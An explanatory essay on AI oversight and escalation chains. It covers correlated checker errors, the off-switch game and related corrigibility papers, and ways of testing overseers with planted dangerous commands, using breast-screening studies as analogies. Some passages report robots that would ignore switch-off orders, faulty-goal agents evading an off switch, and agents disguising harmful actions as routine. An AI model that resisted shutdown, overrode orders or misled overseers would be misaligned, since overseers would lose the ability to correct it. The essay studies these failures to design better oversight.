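### A human who misses 20% and an AI system that misses 40%

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the independent calculation to defend AI safety assistants in laboratories. The developers of the LabSafety Bench test had concluded that current models were unsafe for such work because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that an assistant that misses 40% of hazards can still help a researcher who misses 20%, because both would miss only 20% × 40% = 8%. The table also shows the result with a correlation of 0.5.

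| Researcher misses | Assistant misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 50%, when tired | 30% | 15% | 26% |

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the assistant that misses 40% lowers the researcher's miss rate by about 2 percentage points, instead of 12 with no correlation. That is still an improvement, so Radpour is right that a model can fail an accuracy test and yet be useful as a second check. The assistant helps the tired researcher most, cutting the miss rate by about half even when their errors are correlated.

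Radpour argues that a language model's errors are largely uncorrelated with a researcher's because the model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That removes some causes of shared errors but not all. A researcher and an assistant that read the same written protocol may both overlook static electricity because the protocol doesn't mention it.

A correlation of 0.5 is close to what similar judges show. It was about 0.47 for the English mammogram readers, even after excluding every cancer found only at the next screen, and 0.56 for three leading models in 2026. The correlation may be lower between a person and a model. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only 0.09. But the testers missed so many commands that it could not have exceeded 0.14, so this is weak evidence about attentive people.

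The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning and stays as careful as before. If the researcher became less careful and missed 25% of hazards instead of 20%, the pair would miss about 21% at a correlation of 0.5, slightly more than the researcher originally missed alone. Radpour recognizes over-reliance as the most dangerous kind of failure and wants benchmarks to measure how errors correlate. People who hear many false warnings also have good reason to stop acting on them, though Radpour treats false alarms as mere "operational friction".

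### The floor on long chains

Adding checkers cannot help with cases that all of them would miss. Suppose 5% of dangerous actions look safe to every checker, and each checker independently misses 20% of the rest. One checker misses 24% overall, and *n* checkers together miss 5% + 95% × 0.2ⁿ. The table compares this miss rate with the one a developer would expect after measuring 24% for one checker and assuming that all misses are independent. It also assumes that each checker wrongly stops 5% of safe actions, independently of the others.

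| Checkers | Expected miss rate if independent | Actual miss rate | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 5% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 5.03% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.00006% | 5.00% | 40% |

The second checker does almost as much good as the developer expects. From the fourth onwards, each addition mainly produces false alarms.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families tended to err on the same items. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. They answered unanimously on 319 items, and were wrong on 9% of those. By the formula for the effective number of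 judges, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Smarter ways of weighting their votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

People may have been divided on some of the 51 items, so that the "wrong" answer was merely the less popular one. But in about half of the errors on these items, the models marked a contradiction where people did not, which suggests a shared tendency. A tenth model might also have got some of the 51 right, so the floor may be lower than 5.1%.

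According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a checker that uses different evidence may look barely independent on average and still help in a small, identifiable set of cases where a single vote decides the outcome. A developer could therefore reserve a resource-intensive test for commands that split the existing reviewers. This would not lower the floor, however, because the floor consists of dangerous commands that all the reviewers approve. To lower it, a checker must be able to detect the fact the reviewers lack, and must examine some commands they have all approved. In the example above, a backup check that caught 60% of the undetected dangerous actions would lower the floor from 5% to 2%, while adding any number of the same kind of reviewer would leave it at 5%.

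### The off-switch game

So far the developer has decided when the agent asks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would choose to let a person stop it. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, it does not know. The result is worth *U* if the robot acts at once and 0 if it switches itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

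Suppose the human allows every action that is good for them and stops every action that is bad. Waiting is then worth *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so on average it is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about what people want gives a robot a reason to keep its off switch.

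Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example by Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, to show how much the value of asking depends on the human being right. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The table also shows a more confident assistant and how often Alice could answer wrongly before asking became a mistake.

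| Assistant's belief about the value | Book without asking | Ask, if Alice is never wrong | Asking pays if Alice errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% of the time |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of the time |

The inequality for unequal harms applies here too. The confident assistant estimates a 10% chance that the booking is bad, with an average loss of 5, and a 90% chance that it is good, with an average gain of 45. If Alice never made mistakes, asking her would save only 0.5 on average, so even rare mistakes would outweigh that benefit.

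Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the same trade-off for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *P*,

where *s* measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value and *P* is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting, and an erratic human counts against it. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

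A robot programmed to be less certain than its evidence warrants would wait more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it would also be less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### What the game leaves out

The original game has one round, asking carries no penalty, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), relaxed the first two conditions. With many rounds ahead, a robot whose proposal is rejected has a reason to ignore an instruction to switch off, so that it can suggest something else. Letting the human reply "wait" as well as "off" fixes this problem. When asking carries a penalty, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave think this may be what people want, since few would keep a household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug.

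Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn what the human wants in another way, it might disable the switch, find that out, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human veto is an obstacle to an agent whatever its goal. It calls an agent's uncertainty about its goal the strongest available reply, but adds that this reply weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is too irrational.

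Deferring can also be a mistake when the human reasons perfectly but lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

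| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code. If it can also tell the human which code it has, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations, and asking is worth 2. An agent that asks "may I run this?" without explaining what it knows can therefore make its overseer look less useful than they are. But Garber and colleagues warn that partial communication can make the best assistant defer less.

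### Should a robot obey a mistaken order?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a human who gives the robot a series of orders. They make four assumptions:

- The human and the robot want the same outcome.
- The human knows what they value, and the robot does not.
- The robot can learn what the human values from the orders.
- The human sometimes gives an order that does not serve those values.

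"Should Robots Be Obedient?" measures a robot's *autonomy advantage*, which is how much better it does on average than a robot that follows every order. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model of the human never does worse than an obedient one, and does better unless the human is always right. As it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best for the human. An erratic human's orders leave more room for improvement, but they are less informative, so the robot learns more slowly.

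The result depends on the robot having the right model of what the human cares about. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out some of these things disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better. If a coding agent has learned that a user likes a tidy repository, but its model omits legal duties to keep records, an order to preserve old branches will look to it like a mistake.

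Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first few orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if the model often can't. They conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Overseers for an agent whose goals may be wrong

A robot with a wrong model can still be trying to help, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose objective may contain a programming error. The robot has a 90% chance of having the right objective and a 10% chance of having one with a sign error, which can make a harmful action look attractive. That action is harmful half the time, and the human then loses 50. The human therefore faces a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, and can never gain more than 2.

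An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty version will conclude that it has no reason to obey. If the switch works whatever the robot concludes, the human can assign a safe task worth 1 and switch the robot off if it does something else. This policy is worth 0.9 on average. On Carey's figures, even a human who failed to stop the faulty robot a fifth of the time would still gain about 0.4 on average, and would break even at a failure rate of about 37%.

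An overseer who makes more mistakes than the agent in ordinary work can still add safety. Suppose an overseer needlessly stops 10% of safe actions but also stops 60% of actions that come from a wrong goal. If one escalated action in 1,000 comes from a wrong goal, consulting is worthwhile when such an action is more than about 170 times as harmful as a needless stop. Wiping a company's records could easily be that harmful, but leaving a repository untidy would not be.

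An agent with a wrong goal cannot do this calculation reliably, because it judges harm by that goal. Neth makes a similar point about the off-switch game. A confident robot that overrides a fallible human may be behaving sensibly, or it may have started from strange beliefs about what people want. The switch was meant to protect people from such beliefs. So when the concern is a wrong goal, the developer should set the trigger and enforce the stop outside the agent's control. In Carey's example, the protection disappears if the robot can find a way around the switch.

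The overseer must also be able to recognize the harm. An agent that presents a harmful action as routine will lower the 60% detection rate, and if the overseer can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, consultation only adds needless stops.

### Permission and responsibility

Some questions to an overseer are requests for permission. A surgeon usually knows more than the patient about whether an operation is likely to succeed, but still needs the patient's consent. This would be true even if patients were often wrong about medicine, because the surgeon isn't asking for a second opinion. A user may likewise decide that an agent should keep some old branches even if deleting them would do no harm. A stronger model may predict the user's answer very well, but its approval doesn't give the agent permission.

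Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Even if the robot were confident, and probably right, that people would accept this, most people would want it to ask first.

Another reason to consult an overseer is accountability, as when an official hears appeals against an algorithm's decisions. This works only if the official has the information, time and power to overrule the algorithm; otherwise the official just takes the blame for its mistakes. Consulting an overseer for permission or accountability doesn't make the overseer better at finding errors, so the developer still needs separate protection against them.

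### Conditions for consulting an overseer

| Situation | Consulting helps if | It changes little if | It does harm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's answer replaces the first one | The first decider's error rate on escalated cases is above *h* / (*c* + *h*) | The error rate is close to that level, or the overseer nearly always copies | The error rate is below that level and the errors are equally harmful |
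| The overseer can only stop actions | They catch dangerous actions that the first check missed, with few false alarms | They stop only what the first check already stops | False alarms and delay cost more than the extra catches save, or the first check becomes careless |
| The chain already has several checkers | The new one has different evidence or different weaknesses | The remaining dangerous actions look safe to the new one too | It adds mainly false alarms |
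| The agent sends more cases to the same person | The person still has attention to spare | The extra cases are ones that both would get right | The extra cases make the person less careful about dangerous ones |
| The agent's goals may be wrong | The overseer can recognize the harm and enforce a stop | The agent can ignore or avoid the stop | Needless stops cost more than the rare disasters they prevent |
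| The decision belongs to someone else | That person understands the choice and is free to refuse | The agent asks someone with no authority over the matter | The person takes the blame for a choice they could not judge |

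## How can an escalation chain be tested before it is relied on?

Whether an overseer adds safety depends on the correction rate, the harmful-override rate and the joint miss rate, none of which are in an ordinary approval log. To measure them, a developer needs to know each judge's separate decision and the right answer, including in cases where nobody raised an alarm.

### Two verdicts for every case

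The agent should record its own verdict before the overseer sees the case. Signatures like those of the nurses in the children's hospital do not show what each person would have concluded alone. English screening units store each reader's opinion as well as the final decision, so researchers could count the cancers that only the second reader had flagged.

The developer should also hide the agent's verdict from the overseer on a random sample of cases. Choosing the cases at random avoids the differences between centres that complicated the English comparison of blinded and unblinded readers. The sample can be fairly small. If overseers approve 97% of requests when they see the agent's verdict and 90% when they don't, comparing 200 requests with the verdict shown and 200 with it hidden would detect the difference about four times in five.

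Suppose an agent and two candidate overseers separately judge the same 1,000 dangerous commands. The developer can then sort the cases by which of the three were right.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and overseer both right | 850 | 880 |
| Only the agent right | 50 | 20 |
| Only the overseer right | 50 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Correction rate | 50% | 80% |
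| Harmful-override rate | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Joint miss rate | 5% | 2% |

The agent alone would let 100 of these unsafe commands through. If the overseer had the final say, overseer A would also let 100 through and overseer B only 40, yet both agree with the agent equally often. Kappa, which misleads when one verdict is rare, is higher for A, the worse overseer (0.44), than for B (0.24). A second table, for safe commands, would show the false alarms.

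In the test, the overseer should judge every case, and the developer should record which ones the agent would have escalated. If the agent made 100 errors and would have escalated only 50 of them, the overseer could correct about 40, and at least 60 dangerous commands would get through.

### Standard test sets

Dangerous commands are too rare in real use to test an escalation chain quickly, and screening programs have the same problem with cancers. *Look how far we have come* reports 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries, so an audit of routine work can take several years to show how good a reader is.

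Britain therefore also tests its screening readers on mammograms whose outcomes are known, through a compulsory scheme called PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe the scheme in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. It issues two sets of 60 cases a year, with far more cancers than a reader would normally see. The NHS Breast Screening Programme expects services to compare readers' test results with their performance in actual screening every year.

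In *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) gave one test set to 110 readers from six countries. Ten radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, had judged whether the cases were suitable. The normal cases had stayed clear for three years, and the set included 18 breasts with cancer confirmed by biopsy. Readers found 74% of them on average, but individual scores ranged from none to all 18.

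Eighteen cancers are too few to rank readers. A reader who finds 14 of the 18 (78%) could have a true detection rate from 52% to 94%. A very low score is still a good reason to investigate, and three readers scored below 20%. Because everyone reads the same images, a set with more cancers could also show which pairs of readers have the fewest cancers that both miss.

Test scores have some connection with performance in live work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those with higher sensitivity on the test improved their live detection rate more (correlation 0.69). Readers with lower specificity on the test also tended to improve more, so some may simply have started recalling more women.

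### When half the cases are harmful

People judge differently when harmful cases are common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an American hospital over nine months. They gave the cases false names and records, and added them so slowly that cancers still made up about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw. No radiologist reported recognizing one as a test case.

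The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed. The session differed from ordinary work in other ways. The readers knew that no patient depended on it, but as Evans and colleagues point out, that should have made them less careful.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a larger shift with mammograms from 379 Swedish women with cancer and 379 without. Three radiologists read the mammograms in pairs and discussed any that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later they repeated the exercise, this time with an AI system's scores and marks visible.

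| | Original screening | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and lowered their threshold for raising an alarm. The comparison with the original screening is imperfect because different radiologists did that screening, and they had access to medical histories that the radiologists in the test did not. The radiologists in the test also had no earlier images, which probably accounts for some of the extra false alarms.

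Whatever the cause, the test results would predict the results of ordinary screening very poorly. At a specificity of 67%, about 320 of 989 women without cancer would get false alarms, compared with about 16 at the original readers' rate.

The AI system's threshold suited ordinary screening, and using the system moved the radiologists back towards that threshold. With its help they found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had previously found. A developer should therefore test overseers with the same monitors and warnings they will have at work.

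Planting dangerous commands among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, largely avoids the problem. The test environment must stop a planted command from running even if the overseer approves it. A model that reviews each command in a fresh conversation cannot learn how common dangerous commands are, so their frequency should affect AI overseers less, though they may treat an obviously artificial case differently.

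### How many dangerous commands?

To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

cases. For a joint miss rate of 2%, measured to within one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0001, or about 750 dangerous commands. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

If the chain misses nothing in *n* cases, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With a miss rate of *p*, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A chain that catches all of 100 dangerous commands could therefore still have a miss rate of 3%, and bringing that limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 commands without a miss.

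If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous, 750 dangerous commands will turn up in about 750,000. Planting them is faster. If 50 developers each handle 100 requests a day, including one plant, they will see 750 plants in 15 working days.

Measuring the correction rate takes more cases, because only the agent's errors count toward it. If the agent misjudges a tenth of the 750 commands, the overseer has 75 errors to correct, and a measured correction rate of 60% is accurate only to within 11 percentage points.

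The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Testing 30 versions of each of 25 commands would produce 750 cases but reveal little more than 25 separate weaknesses.

### Cases that nobody flagged

Planted commands test only for dangers that somebody thought of. To find others, the developer has to check real commands that every judge passed. Many audits leave out such cases. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* calculates each reader's misses from cancers that only one of the two readers detected, so it doesn't count cancers that both missed.

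*Verification bias* arises when researchers check flagged cases more often than the rest. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which a scan flags 100 of 500 patients.

| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Scan normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, there would be 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans and 67 among the 100 with abnormal scans, so the true sensitivity would be 67 out of 117, or 57%. Allowing only for chance in the number of missed cancers found by biopsy, which was five, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 38%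 to 80%. This helps explain why such corrections were inadequate in the paper's simulations when few missed cases were found.

A random audit of an agent's commands runs into the same shortage. Suppose 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous and the chain stops 98 of them. An auditor who checks 1,000 of the roughly 99,000 commands it passed has a 98% chance of finding nothing dangerous. If the auditor finds nothing, the 3/*n* rule implies that up to 0.3% of the passed commands, or about 300, could still be dangerous. With 300 missed and 98 stopped, the joint miss rate would be 75%.

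The developer can audit more efficiently by checking risky kinds of command heavily and sampling the rest lightly. If both missed commands were among 2,000 that deleted or overwrote something, checking all 2,000 would find them, provided the auditor had evidence that the first judges lacked, such as a list of backups. To estimate the overall rate, the developer should weight each finding by the inverse of the sampling rate for that kind of command.

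Screening services also learn from misses discovered later. According to *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, English services should review the earlier mammogram within six months of an interval cancer diagnosis. A bad deletion may go unnoticed until somebody needs the file, so developers should make such losses easy to report and trace each one to the command that caused it.

### What counts as a miss

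A test also needs a sound reference standard. Expert panels can be wrong, as the initial disagreements among the B-Path specialists suggest. When real misses are rare, even a few wrong labels can outnumber them. Suppose a panel labels 1,000 commands dangerous but 30 of them are harmless. Good judges will pass those 30, the test will count them as misses, and a true joint miss rate of 2% will appear as about 5%. If the panel has the same blind spots as the judges, it will label some dangerous commands safe. The judges' misses on those commands won't be counted, so the measured rate will be too low.

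Counting misses by follow-up avoids relying on a panel, but it includes some cancers that nobody could have seen. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995) reviewed the earlier, supposedly clear mammograms of 134 women with breast cancer in *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*. They classed 12% as screening errors and 26% as showing minimal signs. Most of the rest showed nothing. The miss count is therefore 16 if only screening errors count, about 51 if minimal signs count too, and 134 if every cancer counts.

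Other reviews disagree about the proportions. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) says nearly half of missed cancers are visible in retrospect. That is well above the estimate for interval cancers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, which admits that its units classify them differently. Hindsight contributes to the disagreement. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis. Someone who reviews a command after it has destroyed data will also find the warning signs obvious. A fairer test would mix that command with harmless ones and give them to reviewers who don't know what happened.

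Quinn and colleagues also had no follow-up data for 34,340 women at repeat screens, and counted them as free of cancer unless the current screen had found it. The count of joint misses therefore leaves out any cancers found in these women later.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for flagged cases than for the others inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A developer would make this mistake by having engineers investigate every blocked command but assuming that approved commands were safe if nobody complained. Running a sample of blocked and approved commands in an isolated copy of the system would put both through the same test.

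### A guarantee for released answers

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) worked out how many expert evaluations a developer needs before letting an AI system release some answers without human review. In their system, one model answers a question and another scores the answer and suggests changes. The system releases the first answer that reaches a cut-off score. If none does within a set number of attempts, the question goes to a human expert.

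Before launch, experts mark a sample of the answers that the system would have released under different cut-offs. The method approves a combination of cut-off and number of attempts only if the experts find so few errors that a true error rate at or above the tolerated level, α, would be implausible. It allows for the number of combinations tried, then chooses the approved one that releases the most answers. If it approves none, every question goes to an expert. The result is a guarantee that

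P(error rate among released answers ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk of approving a combination that breaks the limit.

Cho and Sun tested this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with α at 5% and δ at 10%. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of evaluations. With 1,000 evaluations, the method sent everything to experts in 27 of the 30 runs. With 5,000, it released 24% of answers on average, with an error rate of 1.2%. They also tested simpler rules that released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95. These rules released answers to 77% to 87% of questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those answers were wrong.

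A thousand evaluations were too few because only about 120 of them concerned the cut-off that turned out to be safe. With so few, a single error could prevent approval.

The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In a simulation, reaching a target level of automation took 600 evaluations when the gap was 5 percentage points and 16,300 when it was 1 point. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth. If a system only just meets the standard, improving it may therefore take the developer less work than proving that it passes.

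### If the experts are wrong

Like Jung and colleagues' guarantee, the one from Cho and Sun limits only disagreement with the people who mark the answers. If *e* is the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong answers the experts reject and *f* the share of right answers they reject, the error rate they measure is

*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose experts reject 60% of wrong answers and no right ones. A measured error rate of 5% then means a true rate of 8.3%. Experts may well miss 40% of wrong answers, because they see only answers the scoring model has already accepted, and the remaining errors are the ones that look right. If experts instead reject many right answers, the guarantee still holds, but the chain approves fewer answers than it could.

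A developer can estimate *s*, the share of wrong answers the experts catch, by planting wrong answers among those they mark. If *s* is 60%, setting the limit on the measured error rate at 3% keeps the true rate below 5%. For a system with a measured error rate of 1.2%, testing against a 3% limit instead of a 5% one would take roughly three times as many evaluations.

The financial test could not show how much expert error matters, because the researchers used the benchmark's answers, which they had corrected, in place of experts' verdicts. They also dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not settle. Experts would probably disagree most about questions like those, and a live system would have to handle them.

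The guarantee also doesn't cover the questions that go to experts. If the system releases 24% of its answers and 1.2% of those are wrong, and experts get 10% of the remaining questions wrong, the whole chain gets 7.9% of all questions wrong, even though the guarantee holds. The developer should therefore test the experts on the escalated questions too.

### Testing again

Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that the models and the mix of questions stay the same. An escalation chain needs a new test when its models, instructions, kinds of task or staff change. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 new British readers found 72% of the cancers in a PERFORMS set, while 726 experienced readers found 86%.

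The same test sets can be used for both people and AI systems. According to Radiology Business, researchers ran a commercial AI system in 2022 on two PERFORMS sets that human readers had completed between 2018 and 2021. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* quotes the researchers' suggestion that such schemes could be a model for checking AI systems regularly.

Reusing a set of test cases makes it easier to compare an old model with a new one, but people may remember the cases and a model may have been trained on them. A developer could keep some cases private for comparison and replace the others each time, adding any real misses found since the last test.
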